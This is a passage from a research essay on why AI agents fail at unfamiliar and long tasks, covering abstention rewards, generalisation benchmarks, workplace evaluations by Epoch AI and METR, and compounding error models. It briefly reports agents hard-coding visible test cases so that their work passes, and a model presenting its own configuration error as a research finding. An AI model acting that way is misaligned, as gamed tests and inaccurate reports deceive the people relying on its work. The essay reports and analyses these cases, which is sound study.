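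RL experiments support the argument about incentives, but they also show that the reward is hard to set. *KARL* (a hallucination study, not the search-agent paper of the same name) reports that right-or-wrong rewards eliminated abstention entirely. A fixed reward for abstaining can have the opposite effect. When a group of responses contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions always earn more, so the model may learn to give up before it learns to answer. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a reward of 0.3 for "I don't know" led one model to abstain on 41% of medical multiple-choice questions. Its wrong answers fell to about 10%, compared with as many as 32.5% at other settings. The same reward made a smaller model abstain on every question.

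*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) objects that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes of hallucination but don't separate their effects in an experiment. Changing the scoring can't supply missing knowledge or make a model good at recognising its own errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that because models recognise their own mistakes only moderately well, they can avoid errors only by withholding many correct answers. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold.

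Models may also fail to follow a stated threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. But the models still ignored the stakes, and with that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by less than one percentage point. The frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' study did abstain more as the threshold rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had never answered. Stating the penalty in a test therefore isn't enough, and developers would probably have to train models to act on it. An early attempt failed to produce different behaviour at different thresholds, though *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for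 Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a newer method designed to do so.

### More data or cleaner data

When there are very few demonstrations, adding more seems to help more than picking better ones. *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that increasing the recordings of a coding agent from 500 to 1,000 reduced the model's prediction error by about 12.7%, while picking the better recordings reduced it by less than 1%. At 2,000 recordings, the advantage of picking the better ones grew to 3.6%. However, prediction error is only a stand-in for success at the job.

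Studies that measured task success support cleaning the training data. In *Meta-Task* (2026), a model trained on 3,221 filtered recordings of terminal work scored 3.3 points higher than one trained on 5,004 recordings selected only for passing the tests. The filter removed successful runs with little to learn from, such as those where the task files gave away the answer. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) found that choosing recordings by how the agent behaved gave a higher overall score than choosing them by outcome alone (30.7 versus 26.1), although choosing by outcome improved results in slightly more of the test settings (8 of 12 versus 7).

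A developer with a few hundred demonstrations should therefore probably collect more, and one with several thousand should start discarding the bad ones. For RL, Zhang and colleagues' results suggest checking the graders before buying more tasks at $200 to $2,000 each. Their full audit was elaborate, but a single model that read each task without running any code agreed with the audit's final verdict 91–95% of the time. Zhang and colleagues haven't tested whether training on tasks checked in this simpler way would produce the same gains.

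## How agents perform on unfamiliar tasks

Correct grading improves an agent only on the kinds of task in its training. On other tasks, the success rate s depends on how well the agent handles unfamiliar work and on what is new about the task. A refund agent might easily apply a new rule but fail at a job where nobody has written down what a good result looks like.

### New examples of a known task

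An evaluator can test the mildest kind of novelty by holding back some of the examples. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) does this with coding agents that build other agents. The coding agent gets a written requirement, such as one for an agent that translates scientific PDFs, and two sample cases for trying out what it builds. The team then freezes the finished agent and tests it on six hidden cases. A language model scores each test from 0 to 100 against a rubric drawn from the requirement. If the finished agent crashes, runs out of time or leaves no readable output, it scores zero.

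Five builders, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each attempted ten such tasks. In 11 of the 50 attempts, the finished product scored at least 90 on its two visible cases, but those 11 products averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One of the 11 had its two visible cases written into its code.

That drop reflects both crashes and poor work. Across all the building tasks, 157 of the 270 hidden tests that the team traced (58%) failed the basic checks, nearly always because the product stopped with an error or, in just 15 cases, ran out of time. Most products did poorly even when they ran. The average over all 300 hidden tests was 11.2, so the 113 traced tests that passed the basic checks can't have averaged more than about 30 (11.2 × 300 / 113).

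A second experiment allows a rough split between the two causes. Wang and colleagues had all ten agents built again and allowed two and a half times as long for each case. The new products averaged 70.3 on the visible cases and 31.5 on the hidden ones, and a third of the hidden tests produced no valid result. If that third had scored as well as the rest, the hidden average would have been about 47. On this estimate, invalid results account for around 16 points of the 39-point gap, and worse performance accounts for the other 23. The two causes overlap, however, because a product may crash when a hidden case contains something its code never handled.

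Wang and colleagues wrote the hidden cases to test parts of the requirement that the visible cases leave out. This is like testing a refund agent on two claims for broken kettles and then giving it claims for lost parcels, which the written policy also covers.

Another part of the study tests performance on new examples more directly. Builders had to improve a working agent's score on an existing benchmark, with visible and hidden cases drawn from the same pool. On average, the versions they chose gained 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the hidden ones. For a set of productivity tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorted requests by keyword and wrote separate instructions for each category it had seen. Its version gained 59.4 points on the visible cases and lost 15.1 on the hidden ones.

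Some of this shrinkage would happen even if no builder fitted its work to the examples. The visible sets had 10 to 50 cases, and the study kept whichever version scored best on them. With ten cases and a success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 16 points, so the version that scores best is often just lucky. But luck doesn't explain why Wang and colleagues also found code fitted to the visible cases in 14 of these 25 attempts.

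More visible cases helped only up to a point. With two instead of none, the average score rose by 34 points for PDF translation and 29 points for making slides. With four, the translation score stayed about the same and the slides score fell from 33.5 to 15.2, though there were only three builds per condition.

AgentSWE is weaker evidence about training coverage than its headline figure suggests, because the hidden cases tested software that a model had written, and nobody trained the model's weights on the two visible cases. The models that wrote the software were also not the strongest of late 2026. The study does show that good performance on a few chosen cases can be almost no guide to performance on the rest of the job, which matters to a retailer that commissions a custom agent.

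Hidden tests can also exaggerate a gap by failing correct work, as the audit of SWE-Gym found for training tasks. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) used two language models to look for tests that check for details missing from the task description. The models flagged 23% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in SWE-bench Pro. The 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks, compared with 88% of the others. When Aggarwal and Hu relaxed the tests, 61% of the failed fixes on flagged tasks passed, which would raise the 31% to roughly 73%. The tests therefore accounted for about three-quarters of the gap between flagged tasks and the others.

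### Changed rules

A counterfactual test changes a rule in a task the model knows well. In ordinary base-10 arithmetic, 14 + 25 = 39, but in base 9, which carries at nine instead of ten, the answer is 40. A model that has learned how addition works should manage both, while one that mostly remembers sums will do much better in base 10.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and other models of the time on 11 tasks, including arithmetic, programming and chess, under both the usual rules and changed ones. The models had some success with the changed rules but did consistently worse than with the usual ones. The researchers also asked simple questions to check whether a model had understood the new rule, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the whole difference.

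*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to models trained to reason at length. It edited each of 279 hard competition problems in two ways, so that the original method still works in one version but not in the other. On the problems that needed a new method, OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 points lower than on the originals, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about 13 points lower. Some errors came from models applying the familiar method without checking whether it still worked.

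These drops probably overstate the effect of unfamiliarity, because a problem that needs a new method may also be harder in itself. The models tested are also now far behind the best. For coding agents, *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) asks in its title whether models have learned SWE-bench or memorised it. The benchmark's bugs come from public software projects, so a model's pre-training data may include the corrected code.

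The retailer's gift rule is a milder change than base 9 arithmetic. Shops already differ in where they send refunds, so training could easily have included a similar rule. Testing the same request under two policies, as described earlier, also mostly avoids confusing unfamiliarity with difficulty, because refunding to store credit is no harder than refunding to a card.

### Games with unknown rules

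The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 gives the agent no instructions, unlike counterfactual tests, which specify what has changed. Its tasks are turn-based games in which the agent has to learn the controls and the winning conditions by acting, and then plan its moves. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people can solve all of them.

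At the start of 2026, ARC Prize held a view close to premise 1 of the ceiling argument, that success depends on training on similar tasks. Its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), described frontier reasoning as "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage". Early results on the new ARC-AGI-3 games were consistent with that view. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, also from ARC Prize, gives scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

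GPT-6 Astra then scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the result depends heavily on the harness. In the standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses features OpenAI designed for the model, which preserve its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations. The scores below are for ARC Prize's semi-private games, at different levels of reasoning.

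| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The 99.9% result is the best of six, but the worst is 96.7%, so reporting the best one makes little difference. With OpenAI's features and maximum effort, the model needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, so it can't have been trying moves at random until something worked.

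The recordings give some idea of how the model succeeded. It wrote a compact set of rules for each game in its own shorthand, listing where objects were, how they affected each other and which moves to make next. In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote small programs for particular games. For a maze with guards, it began with a route finder, added rules for combat and patrols, and compared the program's predictions with what happened on screen.

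This is strong evidence against the strict reading of premise 1, that an agent can succeed at a task only if its training included the task's rules. An agent that can work out hidden rules from a few dozen moves should have little trouble following a refund policy that the harness puts in its prompt.

However, the games share a format, and the rise from under 1% to almost 100% within a few months may partly reflect practice on similar games. If so, each test game was a new task in a familiar kind of environment, and the small models in earlier experiments also did well on such tasks. The older models' scores appear to predate the second harness, so the like-for-like rise is probably from under 1% to 62.7%.

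ARC Prize calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but says it isn't claiming that the model has reached human-level general intelligence. It points out that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world. The games also respond to every move, so a player soon sees that an idea is wrong, whereas the refund agent may never find out that it paid the wrong card.

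### Long-open mathematical problems

By late 2026, AI had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra had helped to solve long-standing problems before its launch, and that it scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level questions. The new proofs are clearer evidence that AI can solve problems whose answers were missing from its training data, because nobody had found them before, whereas benchmark answers may have leaked.

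These proofs show that a model can go well beyond the solutions it has seen. They are new tasks and new combinations of known skills, in terms of the levels of novelty set out earlier, but training covers their domain very densely. The model has read the definitions, the partial results and thousands of proofs that use related methods. Processing a refund takes much less ingenuity, but training may not cover the retailer's software at all.

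The proofs are also weak evidence of reliability. A computer can check a proof written in a suitable formal language, and mathematicians can check others, so a system can solve a famous problem with only one success in many attempts (a high pass@k), whereas the refund agent has to be right on its only attempt.

A list of solved conjectures doesn't refute premise 1 as stated, because the conjectures are famous partly for being hard, and there are no familiar tasks known to be equally hard to compare them with. The proofs and the games do show that an agent can succeed without having seen the same answer or the same rules, so the similarity that matters must be looser than that.

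### Where progress has been fastest

The best evidence of success on new tasks comes from mathematics and games with fixed goals, which are also easy to score and so suit RL particularly well. Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis helps show how much this matters. Epoch tracked four measures of progress: an index that combines many benchmarks, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning programs. It fitted eight kinds of growth curve to past results and compared how well each predicted later ones.

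Progress sped up on three of the measures. In the curves that predicted these measures best, models trained to reason at length improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. The exception was WeirdML, where a single straight line fitted best.

WeirdML, the exception, is a programming test with automatic scoring, so progress on it should have sped up too if easy checking were enough. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL hasn't focused on conditions like WeirdML's, where a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. If so, progress depends on what developers trained for, as in premise 1, and easy checking only makes that training possible. The evidence is thin because Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

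Models also perform unevenly across fields where answers are about equally easy to check. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model set a record on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored three points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the software index. The developers' training choices could explain this, but so could many other differences between the models.

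### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Most jobs have no automatic scoring. To better understand how agents handle ordinary professional work, Epoch AI tested them on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standard it applies to its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Graders used a rubric for each task, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to an agent.

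In October, six models attempted tasks in five categories. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, averaging 65% each. Hong and colleagues stress that this doesn't mean the models can do 65% of the work, since they may have earned their points on the easier parts. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it.

The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that called for judgement. They suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models.

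Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style to work from when it made a graphic, but it produced a chart crowded with too much information. A human designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart.

The November round tested newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score almost the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index. Models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

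These tests are more realistic than most benchmarks, but they cover one small organisation, whose staff both set the standard and did the grading. The standard is also strict, since an 82% draft could still save an employee hours. Epoch AI also reports only on tasks that models can't yet do. For example, it dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work.

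### METR's judgement tasks and other expert work

METR (2026) found a similar divide in AI research when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, before the model's release. One of the five tasks was a speed competition, in which the model has to make a small language model train faster. Another used a set of conceptual arguments that people had already rated. The competition has a measurable result, while the ratings reflect human judgement.

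Newer models showed the same pattern. In its summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) described the model as substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, largely because it did so well in the speed competition. METR was uncertain but thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, covers both kinds of task. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation, but they did worse on tasks that call for judgement. They failed to design a useful evaluation and, according to Newsroom America, were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The update found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

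The two judgement tasks differ in how easily they can be graded. Designing a new evaluation has no answer key, and METR might take days to decide whether a design is any good. But once people have rated a set of arguments, a developer can use the ratings to grade a model automatically. If training on some of the ratings brought a model up to human level on the rest, the lack of an automatic grader would be a good explanation for the shortfall.

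Agents score much lower on GDPx, a broader benchmark of expert work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues worked with 14 specialist data companies to make its 206 tasks, which cover 11 fields, including law, finance, chip design and biology (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). The best model scored 12% when the benchmark appeared on November 1. By November 26, GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3%, and Claude Fable 5.2 had 16.4%.

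Unfamiliarity is only one possible reason for these low scores. The tasks are very hard, and by default law and finance tasks earn credit only if everything is right. Safety filters also stop some models from attempting parts of the cybersecurity, biology and alignment work. GDPx therefore shows that agents still can't do a lot of expert work, but it doesn't show whether this is because their training didn't cover it.

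Figures from inside AI companies also suggest that benchmarks overstate what agents can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that models complete 80% of the time in those companies' own work with estimates extrapolated from benchmarks. The estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Naam's explanation is that real work is messier, but this doesn't specify what makes it messier.

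### Why agents do worse without quick feedback

An agent may do poorly on an unfamiliar task because its training included too little similar work, because success is so hard to check that developers couldn't train for it, or because it lacks information that a new employee would also lack. These explanations call for different remedies and predict different results.

| Explanation | Would more information in the prompt fix it? | Would a skilled newcomer fail too? | Would training on similar tasks fix it? |
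|---|---|---|---|
| Thin coverage | Sometimes, if it includes worked examples | No | Yes |
| Success is hard to check | Rarely | No | Only if someone can grade the attempts or demonstrate good work |
| Missing context | Yes | Yes | No, if the information is specific to one workplace |

The best evidence that missing context can explain low scores on unfamiliar tasks comes from the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses. With the same weights and games, the model's best score rose from 62.7% in the standard harness to 99.9% in one that kept its earlier reasoning. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI trained the model with its reasoning preserved, which would make the standard harness itself unfamiliar. In either case, the low score didn't show that the model couldn't learn the games.

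On one task in Epoch AI's November results, analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached the level of an outside contractor but not that of an employee. A contractor, much as a newcomer would, also lacks an employee's knowledge of how the organisation works, so missing context could explain much of the gap between the models and an employee.

Unfamiliarity explains the other failures less well. The model that drew the crowded chart had plenty of examples of the house style. In the pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had set the limit on answer length itself and could see that 22% of the runs were empty. A careful newcomer would probably have suspected a problem with the setup. In AgentSWE, the written requirement covered everything the hidden cases tested.

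Thin training coverage and difficulty in checking work are hard to separate because difficulty in checking often causes thin coverage. Training includes little of the work that developers can't score, and adding more practice tasks won't help until someone finds a way to grade them.

Progress on WeirdML didn't speed up even though its scoring is automatic, which suggests that training coverage can be thin where success is easy to check. Claude Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable basic chart, although what counts as acceptable is partly a matter of taste. Training data contain enormous numbers of charts, and models can learn from demonstrations without an automatic grader. So if good examples are plentiful, a model can learn a task without success being easy to check.

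Neither result is decisive. WeirdML's restrictions on tools and attempts could themselves have held models back, and a basic chart is much easier to judge than a research plan. A better test would train two copies of a model on one kind of judgement task, such as criticising experimental designs. One copy would practise on many more tasks with the existing rough grader, and the other on the original tasks with expert grades. Coverage would be the tighter limit if the extra tasks helped more, and checking would be if the expert grades did. No AI developer seems to have published such a comparison for a frontier model.

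The evidence from Epoch AI's and METR's tasks is most consistent with a combination of two explanations: training coverage has stayed thin because results are hard to check, and missing context accounts for part of the gap on some tasks. This supports premise 1, but in a weaker form than the small-model experiments suggested. Frontier agents can handle new rules and new problems where training was dense and results were easy to check, but they are much less dependable at work judged by a different standard.

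### Sorting the refund agent's failures

The retailer can apply similar tests to its 40 weekly failures on unusual requests. It first runs each request several times on a copy of its systems to find the ones that always fail. It then gives the agent whatever an experienced clerk would know about those requests, such as the location of the second parcel or the unwritten rule on store credit. If the agent now succeeds, the failure came from missing context, and the retailer can fix it by changing a tool or the instructions.

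If the agent still fails, the retailer can give the same file to a newly hired clerk. If the clerk also fails, the instructions are probably still incomplete. If the clerk succeeds, the cause is more likely the agent's training, which may have missed this kind of task or taught the wrong behavior through a faulty grader. Two managers can then decide the request separately. If they agree on the right refund, the model's developer can build practice tasks with a reliable grader. If they disagree, more training data won't help until the retailer decides which refund it wants.

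## How errors build up over long tasks

When a refund goes wrong, the agent has often made only one mistake. It may look up the wrong order, overlook the second parcel or enter the wrong amount, and do everything else correctly. Suppose the agent gets each step right with probability q, regardless of how the other steps went, and a single wrong step spoils the task. It then completes a task of n steps with probability

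q^n.

The refund agent takes about eight steps per request and succeeds on 98% of routine requests but only 60% of unusual ones. An accuracy of 99.75% per step would produce the first rate, and 93.8% would produce the second. A drop of six percentage points in accuracy per step is therefore enough to explain the 38-point drop in success per request.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the number of steps at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s:

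H_s = ln(s) / ln(q).

| Accuracy per step | Success over 8 steps | Success over 80 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93.8% | 60% | 0.6% | 11 |
| 99% | 92% | 45% | 69 |
| 99.75% | 98% | 82% | 277 |
| 99.9% | 99.2% | 92% | 693 |

Raising an agent's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% barely changes its score on a single-step test, but it lets the agent handle tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues argue that short benchmarks can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

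Accuracy per step is an average, so it can hide a weak step. Seven steps at 99.75% and one at 61% also give 60% overall. If noticing the second parcel is the only hard step in an unusual request, the retailer needs to fix that step, and shortening the rest of the process would barely help.

The formula also requires the same accuracy at every step and an agent that never corrects itself. The second requirement is often wrong for agents, which can read an error message and try again. If an agent repairs a share c of its errors before they do harm, its effective accuracy per step becomes

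1 − (1 − q)(1 − c).

When each step has a 93.8% chance of being correct, repairing half the errors raises the success rate on unusual requests from 60% to 78%, and repairing 90% of them raises it to 95%. Taking several votes on each step can also lower the error rate. But while the agent can redo a wrong lookup without harm, it may not be able to recover money sent to the wrong card.

### Situations the demonstrations never contained

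The demonstrations used to train an agent mostly cover situations that a competent clerk would get into. If the agent opens the wrong customer's order, its prompt now contains a mistake that appears in none of the demonstrations, so it has to choose its next step without a relevant example. Training can therefore cover a kind of request thoroughly but not what happens after the agent's own mistakes.

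Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010 how costly this can be. Let ε be the chance that the agent makes a mistake at any one step, measured in situations the expert gets into, and let T be the number of steps. In the worst case, the agent gets everything wrong after its first mistake. A first mistake at step t then produces T − t + 1 wrong steps, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most

ε[T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2.

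The limit on the expected number of wrong steps grows with the square of the task's length. The theorem gives the simpler bound εT², where ε is the chance of a mistake at each step and T is the number of steps. With a 0.25% chance of a mistake at each step, the tighter limit is 0.09 wrong steps in a task of eight steps and 8.1 in a task of 80. If mistakes didn't lead to other mistakes, the expected numbers would be 0.02 and 0.2.

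The bound is on the number of wrong steps. The chance of making at least one mistake still can't exceed εT, so the squared term doesn't affect the success rate on a task that one mistake ruins. The squared term matters when later mistakes add to the damage, for instance if the agent issues a second wrong refund to make up for the first. It also matters when a mistake could be repaired, because an agent in an unfamiliar situation is less likely to find the repair.

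*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The developer trains an agent on an expert's demonstrations, lets it act, and asks the expert what it should have done in each situation it reached. The developer then adds those answers to the training data, retrains the agent, and repeats. The paper applied DAgger to steering a car in a racing game and to playing Super Mario Bros., where a near-optimal planning program served as the expert.

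With DAgger, the extra cost over a task of T steps grows as uTε, plus a constant, instead of T²ε. Here u is the most that one wrong step can add to the cost of the rest of the task if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and ε is the agent's error rate on the combined data, which includes situations the agent reached itself. The guarantee requires a model that can learn the expert's answers well and enough rounds of training, roughly in proportion to T. It also depends on mistakes being recoverable. For a wrong lookup, u is small, but if a mistake ruins everything that follows, u can be as large as T and the cost can again grow with T².

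RL has some of the same advantage, because the model practises in situations its own actions created. Sinha and colleagues trace this use of RL in language models to a 2015 proposal for addressing a similar problem at the level of single words. However, the model can learn to recover from a mistake only if it sometimes recovers by chance.

### Tests of long execution

These bounds describe the worst case, and Sinha and colleagues measured what happens in practice. They gave language models a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

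The team had seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, its chance would not have fallen that low until turn 69.

Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, which the simple formula doesn't account for. The prompt was getting longer and filling up with the model's own mistakes. To separate the two causes, the team replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

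Both length and earlier errors reduced accuracy. When the history contained no errors, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3, largely avoided this decline and were almost perfectly accurate. But every model tested in this way, including the largest, became less accurate as the share of errors in its history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to follow a history full of errors with another error.

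Unlike models without reasoning, Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. RL may have trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the text, or the models may benefit because the harness deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, which lets them approach each turn afresh. Removing old turns from the prompt also helped models without reasoning, which supports the second explanation. Telling a model to check its answers didn't fully solve the problem.

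The team then tested how many numbers frontier models from 2025 could each add in a single turn while getting the sum right at least 80% of the time.

| Model | Steps at 80% success | Error rate per step that this implies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The error rates implied by q^n are only a rough guide, because a model can split a sum into parts and check them, so these weren't really thousands of steps that each depended on the last. Refunds also involve more choices than addition, although Sinha and colleagues report self-conditioning in agents on ALFWorld, WebShop and GAIA too.

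Longer tasks can make even reasoning models less accurate on individual steps. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two open reasoning models the same problems at two lengths and compared their accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared. In four experiments, all with the analysis planned in advance, the models did worse on those shared steps when the problem had twice as many steps in total. Mistakes in the extra steps can't fully explain this, because the shared steps came first.

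The longer version also put longer lists in the prompt, which seemed to cause most of the effect on the first model and about half on the second. When Zhao kept the lists the same, asking for more steps made little difference to the first model and helped the second. This suggests that twenty old orders in the refund agent's prompt could do more harm than a few extra steps, though Zhao's task was artificial.

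### METR's time horizon

Counting steps is difficult in real work, because one agent may finish in ten steps what another does in fifty. METR instead measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. It hires professionals to do the tasks against the clock and typically averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent on each task several times, currently six, and fits the curve

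p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the agent's chance of success and t is the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is h, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. The horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, down from about seven months in METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

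A horizon of 27 hours refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times come from people with little background on the project, so they resemble a new freelancer's times more than an experienced employee's. METR also excludes work that splits easily into separate pieces, so processing a thousand refunds would count as one short task done a thousand times.

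Estimates of time horizons have wide margins of error. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). One reason is that METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks in that version of the test and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve the horizons, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. The speed of progress is therefore better established than the horizon of any one model.

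Equal steps on METR's scale also aren't equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Does the failure rate stay constant?

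A retailer needs much more than 50% reliability. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to convert one level into another in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, its success rate falls like the radioactivity of a decaying substance:

p = 2^(−t/h).

This is the q^n formula with minutes in place of steps, and h is the agent's half-life, which is the same as its 50% horizon. Setting p to 80% gives t = 0.32h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon should be 0.0145h, or about 23 minutes for an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours.

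METR's ratios are smaller. In the original paper, 80% horizons were roughly a fifth of 50% horizons. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's 80% figures for two 2025 models. The 80% figure for Claude Opus 4.6 follows from an analysis METR (2026) published in March.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | h | 0.32h | 0.32 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
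| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | just over 1 h | about 0.09 |

Part of this gap comes from METR's choice of curve. Under that curve, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon, so a flatter curve (a smaller β) makes the 80% horizon a smaller fraction of the 50% horizon. The curve also predicts that agents will almost never fail very short tasks. When they occasionally do, the best fit becomes flatter, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

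METR tested how much mistakes on easy tasks matter by counting all of Claude Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rose to around 0.23, so a handful of mistakes on easy tasks had cut it by more than half. Fitting other reasonable curves to the data lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both changes applied fully to Opus 4.6, its ratio would be about 0.28. Errors in the human times probably lower the ratio too.

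The apparent fall in the ratio from o3 to Opus 4.6 may be noise too. Of the curves METR compared, the one that best predicted results on held-out tasks gave every model the same slope, and therefore the same ratio. The ratios are good evidence against a constant failure rate only if the curve is roughly right, which it may not be for Opus 4.6.

The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon affects comparisons with real work. Naam cites an estimate, extrapolated from benchmark scores, that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1. This is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work, which works out to about 12 minutes. But METR's November figure of 27 hours was for 50% success. Multiplying that by a ratio of 0.09 to 0.32 gives an 80% horizon of roughly 2.4 to 8.7 hours, or 12 to 43 times OpenAI's figure. The comparison is rough because the new tasks are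 harder, but the extrapolation may account for much of the gap that Naam attributes to messy work.

### Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty

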